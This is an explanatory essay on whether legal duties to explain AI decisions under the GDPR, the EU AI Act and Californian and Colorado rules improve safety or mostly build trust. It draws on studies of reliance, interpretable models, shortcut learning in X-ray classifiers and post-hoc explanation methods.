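# Do Explanation Requirements for AI Systems Improve Safety or Mostly Build Trust?

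## What explanation requirements demand and how their effects are measured

An explanation requirement is a legal or regulatory duty to give reasons for an AI system's output to the person who uses the system, the person the decision concerns, or someone who inspects the model. In the European Union and a few American states, such duties cover decisions about loans, jobs and access to essential services. They respond to the difficulty of knowing why an AI system produced a particular output. Most current systems learn their rules from data and store them as numerical weights, sometimes billions of them. Even the developers often cannot tell from the weights why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

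Supporters of explanation requirements expect them to improve safety, because someone who sees the reasons behind an output can notice when those reasons are bad. Sceptics suspect that explanations mostly make people comfortable with an output, whether or not it is correct, and many would rather put the effort into testing. Others think that, regardless of the effect on error rates, a person whose loan or parole a machine helped to decide is owed an explanation as a matter of respect or due process.

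European legislators have sought both safety and trust. The opening recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, restates the Act's aims of promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for Europe's national consumer organisations, focuses on errors and describes an explanation as "the minimum requirement to allow consumers to detect mistakes". Uptake and safety can conflict when someone uses AI advice to make a decision, because an explanation that makes wrong advice more convincing raises uptake and lowers safety.

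### Who receives the explanation

Suppose a bank's scoring model recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer is the operator, the person who uses an AI system's advice to make a decision. Doctors using diagnostic tools and judges using risk scores are also operators. The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. An inspector is anyone who examines the model itself rather than a single decision, such as a bank employee who checks it or someone sent by a regulator.

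The loan officer, the applicant and the inspector can catch different mistakes. The loan officer acts before any harm occurs but may have only minutes for each file, and knows little about the applicant beyond what the model already has. The applicant knows the facts of the case best, including whether the bank has the right income on record, but hears the reasons only after the decision. An inspector has time to look across thousands of cases and can find a pattern such as a systematic penalty on part-time workers, but not a typing error in one file. Evidence that explanations help inspectors therefore does not show that they help loan officers.

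The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organisation that uses it professionally the "deployer". "Operator" is its collective term for such companies. The loan officer usually works for the deployer.

### Kinds of explanation

The laws mostly don't specify what form an explanation must take, and the forms differ considerably. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary applicant whom an automated system has turned down. The applicant is 32 years old, with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in the bank. The table uses this applicant to illustrate each form of explanation. The counterfactual example comes from the paper, and the other examples are invented.

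| Kind of explanation | What it is | What the applicant or loan officer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | A model simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation | A points score of 41 against a pass mark of 50, with every item and its points on one page |
| Feature attribution | A share of the responsibility for the output, given to each input | "Account balance −0.21, income +0.04, age −0.03" |
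| Saliency map | A feature attribution for images, shown as highlighted regions | A scanned bank statement with the closing balance lit up |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the output | "Increase your account balance to $14,000" |
| Narrative explanation | Reasons in ordinary prose, now usually from a language model | "Your income is steady, but your savings are low for a loan of this size" |
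| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a language model writes before its answer | "Income covers the repayments, the balance leaves no cushion, so refuse" |

A points score needs no separate explanation because the calculation is the explanation. Feature attributions, saliency maps and counterfactuals are normally post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has run. Narratives are often post-hoc too. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but that order does not show whether it records how the model reached the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. A narrative about low savings would be unfaithful if the output had depended instead on the applicant's postcode.

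SHAP, one of the two most common methods of feature attribution along with LIME, shows what an attribution amounts to. The method splits a prediction into one number for each input plus a baseline, which is the model's average prediction:

prediction = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

If the average applicant scores 0.62 and the bank approves at 0.50 or more, the attributions in the table take this applicant to 0.62 − 0.21 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.42, a refusal. The average plus the attributions always equals the applicant's score. An older applicant would not necessarily score lower, though a reader might infer that from the minus sign beside age. Günther and colleagues point out that each SHAP value can depend on all the inputs, so a change in age may also shift the contributions of income and balance. In their example, a doctor uses a heart-disease model and sees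 that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while a 53-year-old's is about zero. The doctor may conclude that the same patient would get a higher predicted risk if ten years older. In general that holds only for an additive model, one that sums a separate term for each input, and they construct a case in which the plotted values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

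Readers also tend to infer more from a counterfactual than it states, even though counterfactuals look safer because anyone can verify them by running the model again. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and come back in two years with $14,000. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would do no harm and that the offer will still stand when she is 34. If the model has a jagged boundary between approval and refusal, both assumptions can be false while the counterfactual remains formally correct. She cannot know what sort of model the bank runs. Günther and colleagues would require the provider to print the limits next to the explanation, for instance that the advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account.

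The counterfactual also shows the difference between changing one's circumstances to get a better decision and contesting this one as mistaken. If an applicant has $40,000 in savings but the bank has recorded $4,000, she needs to see the recorded figure to contest the decision. Telling her to save another $10,000 helps only if it prompts her to ask what balance the bank has recorded.

### The GDPR and the Court of Justice

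The oldest general rules in this area come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind its Article 22 to a 1978 French statute that barred courts from basing assessments of human behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state a point of view and contest the outcome.

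Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles anyone who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14, in almost the same words, require companies to give this information unprompted.

Scholars argued for years over whether this gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them, because the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which guides interpretation but is not binding, and not in Article 22 itself. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes this dispute and a more practical doubt, that such a right would achieve little because many kinds of automated decision fall outside the GDPR's rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered much of the legal question in two cases about credit scores.

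SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates credit scores and passes them to lenders. In case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a bureau could argue that only the bank, which refused the credit, had made a decision. The ruling brought the bureau within Article 22, and the bureau is the only party that knows how the score was calculated.

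Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the Court decided on 27 February 2025, arose from a phone contract for which an algorithm had rated a customer as financially unreliable. When she asked for the reasons, the scoring company raised several defences, including trade secrecy. BEUC quotes the judgment as requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles" by which it actually reached her result, in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that pleads trade secrecy must still give the contested information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency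 four weeks to supply proper information.

BEUC calls the result a genuine right to explanation, which seems fair given the Court's language. But an explanation is sufficient if the person can use it to exercise other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. Nobody in the case had to show that such explanations lead to fewer wrong scores.

The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions, in Article 22, cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than "a token review", so the rules still apply if a clerk approves every score, but not if a loan officer really weighs the file. The quality of the officer's judgment then depends partly on how the officer responds to what the model displays. The law could also change, as a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in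 August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that permit significant automated decisions more widely, subject to safeguards.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems largely as products and reserves its heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because of their use in areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement, the administration of justice and access to essential services such as credit. Kowalski notes, citing the European Commission's draft guidelines, that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. In this respect the Act reaches further than the GDPR's rule, which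 covers only solely automated decisions.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover, where applicable, the system's features that are relevant to explaining its output and the information deployers need to interpret it. The article does not prescribe an explanation method, such as SHAP or counterfactuals. In practice, providers will look to technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing.

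Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system in use. The provider must design the system so that they can interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The article mentions automation bias by name, so the drafters evidently knew that human oversight can fail because people agree with the system too readily. They relied on awareness, tools for interpretation and the power to override, and assumed that these would support one another.

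Neither article applies yet. Both belong to Chapter III of the Act, and the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

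Under the European Commission's *Article 86* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), a person whom a deployer's decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on output from high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, as many medical devices are. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so an applicant refused by a machine alone will normally use the GDPR, and Article 86 adds most when a person made the decision with a machine's help.

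On its face, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though this is harder to establish than it should be. The article is in Chapter IX, which the amending regulation did not postpone, so the Act's general start date applies. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date is still 2 August 2026, and *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used online copy of the law, gives the same date for the article.

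The practical reach of Article 86 before December 2027 is uncertain for two reasons. First, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed Article 6(2), the provision that classes Annex III uses as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that by postponing three sections by number, the legislators meant to leave the rest unchanged. Second, the revised Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, it would let a lender keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 for as long as the design stays the same. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until a court or clear official guidance settles the matter,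 the GDPR remains the firmer legal basis for someone who wants reasons.

The amending regulation also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power covers the systems the Office supervises itself, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

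### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal counterpart, though older federal lending rules require reasons for refusal. Some states have adopted their own rules. California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, employment and health care, in which the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the system's logic clearly enough for them to understand how it processed their data to produce an output about them. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, actually analyses it and has authority to change the decision, an exemption similar to the GDPR's.

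In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI statute, but before it took effect the state replaced it with a narrower law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and concentrates on disclosure. It applies where automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, so having a human make the decision does not by itself create an exemption. Particle News' *Colorado narrows its AI law and replaces 2024 rules* lists the main obligations: notice before use, a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, a chance to correct data, and meaningful human review. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition of an adverse outcome, which includes a materially worse price as well as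 a loss of access.

The Colorado law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but it could be delayed because the state's attorney general must first finish the implementing rules, which were still an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay the law.

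In a comment to the state on the draft rules, which appears as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill objects to explanations that only name categories of data. A rejected job applicant who is told, truthfully and in plain language, that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. An applicant who learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience against a minimum of twelve can check the record for errors or dispute what the employer counted as relevant.

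Colorado's threshold and the AI Act's matter most for the safety argument because they cover decisions in which a person acts between the model's output and the outcome. Explanations can change what that person does, for better or worse. None of the American or European duties uses a measured drop in errors as the test of a good explanation.

### Measuring trust and safety apart

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system or by counting how often they follow its advice. Both measures can rise while decisions get worse. To see whether an explanation makes an operator safer, researchers have to look separately at cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

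Two failures are possible. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Three quantities describe how a team of one person and one model performs:

- *p* is the model's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right
- *a* is the rate at which users follow right advice
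- *b* is the rate at which they follow wrong advice

In a yes-or-no task, a user who rejects wrong advice automatically lands on the right answer. The team is therefore correct when the user follows right advice or rejects wrong advice:

team accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

A good explanation raises *a*, lowers *b*, or does both. An explanation that only persuades raises both *a* and *b*, and its effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right.

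In an invented example, a model is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, users follow 85% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. Explanations raise these rates to 92.5% and 70%. The results for 100 decisions are as follows.

| Out of 100 decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68 | 74 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 12 | 6 |
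| Wrong advice rejected (errors caught) | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 10 | 14 |
| Advice followed in total | 78 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 |

A company that ran this trial could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy from 78% to 80%. It could report an even larger gain in trust, since users followed the advice in 88 cases, up from 78. But users caught only 6 of the model's 20 errors, down from 10. Accuracy rose only because they rejected good advice less often. If the explanations were meant to help people catch the model's mistakes, they failed, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show this.

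The gain can also become a loss if the model becomes less accurate. Suppose its accuracy drops to 50% on a new population of applicants, but users do not notice and keep following right and wrong advice at the same rates. The team then scores 67.5% without explanations and 61.25% with them. Explanations that added 2 points under normal conditions now lower the score by more than 6, at a time when human checking is most needed.

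Explanations add 0.075 to *a*, which helps in the share *p* of cases where the advice is right, and 0.20 to *b*, which hurts in the remaining share 1 − *p*. The two effects cancel when 0.075*p* = 0.20(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.20/0.275 ≈ 0.73. These explanations therefore improve team accuracy when the model is right more than about 73% of the time and reduce it when the model is right less often. Two experiments could thus find opposite effects on team accuracy, even if participants behaved identically, because the model was right 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other.

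Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in most real tasks some mistakes are more harmful than others. At 80% model accuracy, the explanations in the example prevent six cases of underreliance and create four of overreliance. If a case of overreliance is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a case of underreliance, the explanations do net harm even though accuracy goes up. In medicine or aviation, where human oversight is meant to stop rare but serious failures, that ratio could plausibly be much higher.

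The model alone would score 80% here. Explanations have only brought the team up to that level, so the improvement is over a team that was doing worse than the model alone. A study that compares people who have an explained AI only with people who have no AI cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. It also needs a third group that gets the same advice without explanations.

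An experiment that can settle these questions must use cases with known answers and include enough wrong advice to estimate *b* with some precision. This is difficult when the model is very accurate. If it errs in 2 cases out of 100, a participant who works through 50 cases will see one error on average. Researchers often plant extra errors, which improves the estimates but may also make participants warier than they would be at work. When a task has more than two possible answers, the second term of the formula shrinks, because participants who reject wrong advice may still not find the right answer. A doctor who rightly overrules a diagnosis, for example, still has to find the correct one.

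The formula describes operators. Explanations to inspectors mainly affect *p*, because a developer who sees that a model relies on an irrelevant input can fix it before any loan officer uses the model. In the example, raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.85 without giving loan officers any explanations would bring the team to 79.75%, almost the same gain as explaining every decision to every user, and without the loss of vigilance. For affected persons, the natural measure is the number of wrong decisions they get reversed minus the number of right decisions their challenges overturn. This measure tends to miss wrong approvals, because people wrongly refused a loan have reason to complain, but those approved for a loan they cannot repay will probably not ask for an explanation.

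## The view that explanations make AI systems safer

People who hold this view expect explanations to prevent harm in three ways. A doctor or loan officer who sees the reasons for a piece of advice can reject it when the reasons are bad. Someone who examines the model itself can find faults that its accuracy score does not reveal. And a firm that will have to give reasons may decide not to deploy a model it cannot explain. In the formula above, operators who check reasons should follow less wrong advice (a lower *b*), and inspectors and cautious firms should reduce the wrong advice that reaches operators (a higher *p*).

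### What an operator could catch

In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) present the cases for and against explanations in intensive care. They compare an explanation to a colleague's second opinion. A doctor who is told only that a patient is likely to develop sepsis can accept or ignore the warning. If she also learns which entries in the record drove the warning, she can check them against the patient's condition and treat any treatable factors. She can also take responsibility for the decision, which is hard to do when she does not understand the advice.

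Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that operators also need to know what a model leaves out. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The score does not include how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they would notice it if they could see the calculation.

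Showing the inputs also exposes typing errors, which seem to be common in COMPAS forms. The score is based on more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). With three inputs, the figure would be about 3%.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

The best-known fault that an inspector found by reading a model comes from a project of the mid-1990s. Researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher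 risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced if-then rules the researchers could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. These patients did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

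An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed this. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model scored better if it rated asthmatics as low risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under the usual care. But it needs repair before doctors use it to choose a patient's care.

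Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural network. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned it because the rule learner had. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might have learned a similar pattern about pregnant women, for instance, if they had also received unusually aggressive care. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could correct it by changing one number.

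Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = baseline + one term for each input + terms for a few pairs of inputs

A doctor can look at each term as a graph and delete or redraw it. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but had not confirmed it. The readable model also had the highest AUC of those they compared, at 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, both of which are hard for people to read.

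### X-ray classifiers that relied on shortcuts

An image classifier has no list of terms to read, so inspectors need post-hoc methods. In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with the training data. Many of the groups had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources would reveal the diagnosis.

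The three researchers at the University of Washington trained their own networks the same way. They used 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. When they tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first set. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease on it.

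They then looked for what the networks were using. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality marker, a letter that identifies the left or right side of the body. A second technique used another neural network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the lungs, but often also the markers and image borders.

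Finally, they tested these clues by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the log-odds more.

Testing at a new hospital had already revealed a problem, and the explanations showed what it was. DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing alone would not always be enough, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. For example, networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays at both sites. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both, a classifier could score well on new data by recognising men. They conclude that hospitals should not deploy such models without using explanations to check for shortcuts.

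That conclusion is a little too strong, since inspectors can find some shortcuts without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether detectors that respond only to a particular property, such as image sharpness, could separate positive from negative images. They could in COVIDx, an early public dataset. But someone has to suspect a shortcut before building a detector for it, whereas a saliency map can draw attention to one nobody had thought of.

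For the audit, the team examined hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek told the university's Allen School (2021) that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of images and that problems "only become clear once you look at many". The harm the audit prevented is hard to estimate, because DeGrave thought these models were rarely or never used clinically.

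### Explanation needs intuition

The asthma rule looked wrong only because the people reading it knew that asthma is dangerous. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) generalizes this point by separating two properties of machine-learning models that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules even when they have them in full, and nonintuitive if they can understand the rules but don't see why they should hold. An explanation addresses only inscrutability. To judge whether a rule is good, people rely on intuition, meaning common sense or professional expertise.

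Human intuition is a powerful check on a model because people know much that isn't in its training data. Abgrall and colleagues mention a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that relied heavily on visits from a priest. Most people would see at once why that works and why it would stop working if visiting habits changed.

However, intuition gives little help with patterns that are merely strange. In one study that Selbst and Barocas discuss, employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. That could be a coincidence or a sign of some useful trait, and the rule does not show which. People also invent stories too easily. A standard example in the field is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and the story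 had seemed equally convincing both ways. They propose making firms document how they built a model and why they made their choices, so that reviewers can rely on more than intuition.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also point out that an explanation can reveal that a model makes errors without showing that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. That conflicts with a sound intuition, so the model must be wrong for some similar applicants, but it may still be right about her. This is enough reason for an inspector to investigate the model. An applicant who wants her refusal overturned needs more evidence, as does a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model in her case.

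### Firms that have to give reasons

Explanation requirements could also prevent harm by discouraging companies from developing some products in the first place. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin suggests that BreezoMeter might never have developed the product if it had been required to make its models transparent. She sees a general incentive problem, because a company can earn money from a secret model while the model's mistakes harm other people.

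Her suggestion about BreezoMeter is a guess, but there is better evidence from American lending. Federal law requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit, and Selbst and Barocas report that lenders have for decades limited themselves to fairly few inputs and simple methods. Lenders also commonly constrain a model so that the score can move in only one direction as an input rises, which makes it easy to generate the reasons automatically. So a duty to explain can change which models firms build, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. Selbst and Barocas note that lenders may have given up some accuracy.

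The deterrent also depends on how strict the duty to explain is. A firm that can satisfy the law with a post-hoc explanation can keep whatever model it likes. Rudin criticized the GDPR for this, and on her reading it might not even require the explanation to be accurate. The Court of Justice has since required companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, but not to use simpler models.

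Rudin goes further and proposes banning black boxes (models that are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow) for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require a firm introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that too broad a ban could keep companies out of areas where machine learning would help.

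### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

The ban would cost little if Rudin is right that accuracy need not suffer. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS predicted rearrest about as well as a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
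- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three priors

Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset usually allows many models that fit almost equally well, and that the larger this group of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. She adds that people can improve a model they understand. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models to find faults in the data and correcting them.

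The main objection is that some tasks need a complicated model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". But they argue that interpretable models involve trade-offs and may predict less accurately in medicine and other fields. A hospital that accepted less accurate predictions might harm more patients than it protected.

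For tables, the evidence from 2026 mostly favours Rudin. Much of it concerns the explainable boosting machine, which developed from the readable pneumonia model. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), this model reached an AUC of 0.843 on a test set of 88,413 people, and the best black box reached 0.844. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar result across 24 real-world datasets, where the explainable boosting machine scored 0.908 and the leading black box 0.909.

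The agreement weakens as models get smaller. In the same benchmark, two smaller models trailed the leaders by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points. Explainable boosting machines can be very large. An early relative, Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms. Rudin herself cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. An analyst could work through the model's most important terms in a few weeks, but a judge could not take them in during a hearing. So the models that match black boxes most closely are better suited to inspectors than to operators.

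The objection is still credible for data that is not in tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally performing best where data is plentiful, and additive models as weaker where many inputs interact at once. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. This is promising, but there is now much more evidence for tables.

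### What the view predicts about operators

If explanations make operators safer, people who see them should override wrong advice more often than people who get the same advice without them, and the benefit should outweigh any harm from rejecting correct advice. Experiments can test this directly. The pneumonia and X-ray cases do not test it, because the people who found those faults were researchers with whole datasets, plenty of time and the freedom to run further tests.

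Some of their findings might carry over to a hospital ward. A doctor treating a patient who was struggling to breathe would probably object if an explanation listed asthma as lowering the patient's risk. She would be much less likely to catch the problem with the X-rays, because a single saliency map might highlight the lungs along with a corner of the image and give her no reason to distrust the diagnosis. Yet many explanation requirements, including Article 14 of the AI Act, are for people like her or the patient, who see one case at a time.

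## The view that explanations mostly build trust and that testing protects people better

Sceptics doubt that a doctor or loan officer can tell from an explanation whether an AI system's advice is right. They expect the explanation to make her feel that she understands the model and can trust it, whether or not that trust is justified. They would rather see evidence that the system works, from tests on new cases, trials that measure what happens to people, and continued checks after deployment. Much of their argument comes from medicine, where regulators already judge drugs this way.

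### Reasons fitted afterwards

In July 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* against making explanations a condition for approving medical AI. They were criticizing post-hoc explanations, in which a second algorithm typically learns to imitate a black box's outputs, often only for cases similar to the one being explained, and its simpler reasoning serves as the explanation. The black box still makes every prediction. The imitation is never perfect (if it were, a hospital could use it instead), so its reasons may not be the black box's. Babic and colleagues call what a doctor gets from such an explanation "ersatz understanding".

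Explanations also have practical problems. Changing a few pixels in an image might produce a very different explanation. Users tend to interpret explanations to fit what they already believe, and can become overconfident. If regulators approve only models that simpler models can imitate well, patients may lose the accuracy of more complex ones in areas such as image recognition and genetics.

Most of these objections don't apply to inherently interpretable models, which Babic and colleagues prefer for some decisions. For example, if a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, the researchers would accept some loss of accuracy so that everyone can know the rules in advance.

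Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also argued in 2021 that explainable AI offers medicine a false hope. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), which disagrees with them, their main point is that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but not decide whether to believe its prediction about one patient. Cinà and colleagues largely concede this for images. If a saliency map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the network recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same pixels. They think patient records are different, because a doctor who sees that a prediction is based on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense.

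*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers including Ghassemi, has since made the argument more general. It presents post-hoc explanation as a paradox. If an explanation captured everything a black box does, the model would no longer be a black box, but an explanation that captures less is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. The paper concludes that researchers should stop trying to repair such explanations and work on verifying outputs instead.

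The paradox proves less than they suggest. An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be right about what matters, as the saliency maps were when they led DeGrave and colleagues to the markers on X-rays. But those researchers could check the maps with further tests, which a doctor with only one X-ray can't do.

### Why an empty reason can work

In ordinary life, people who can give a reason for their advice usually know more than people who can't, so it makes sense to treat a reason as a sign of competence. Checking the reason takes effort, and often knowledge that the listener lacks. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) suggest in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that willingness to discuss a topic can lend credibility, even without a logical argument. Software can attach a reason to every output, good or bad, so the presence of a reason doesn't indicate competence, though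 people may still assume it does.

The classic evidence is an experiment at a library photocopier, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked 120 people who were about to make copies whether she could go first. She gave either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one, which psychologists call "placebic" ("because I have to make copies"). When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one.

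When she had twenty pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than none, so people seem to pay more attention when agreeing would inconvenience them more. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, returned to the copying machines and found in a first study of 82 people that some reasons got less compliance than others, which suggests that people do listen to the content. Even so, a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the original study and found unsceptical mentions in recent journals.

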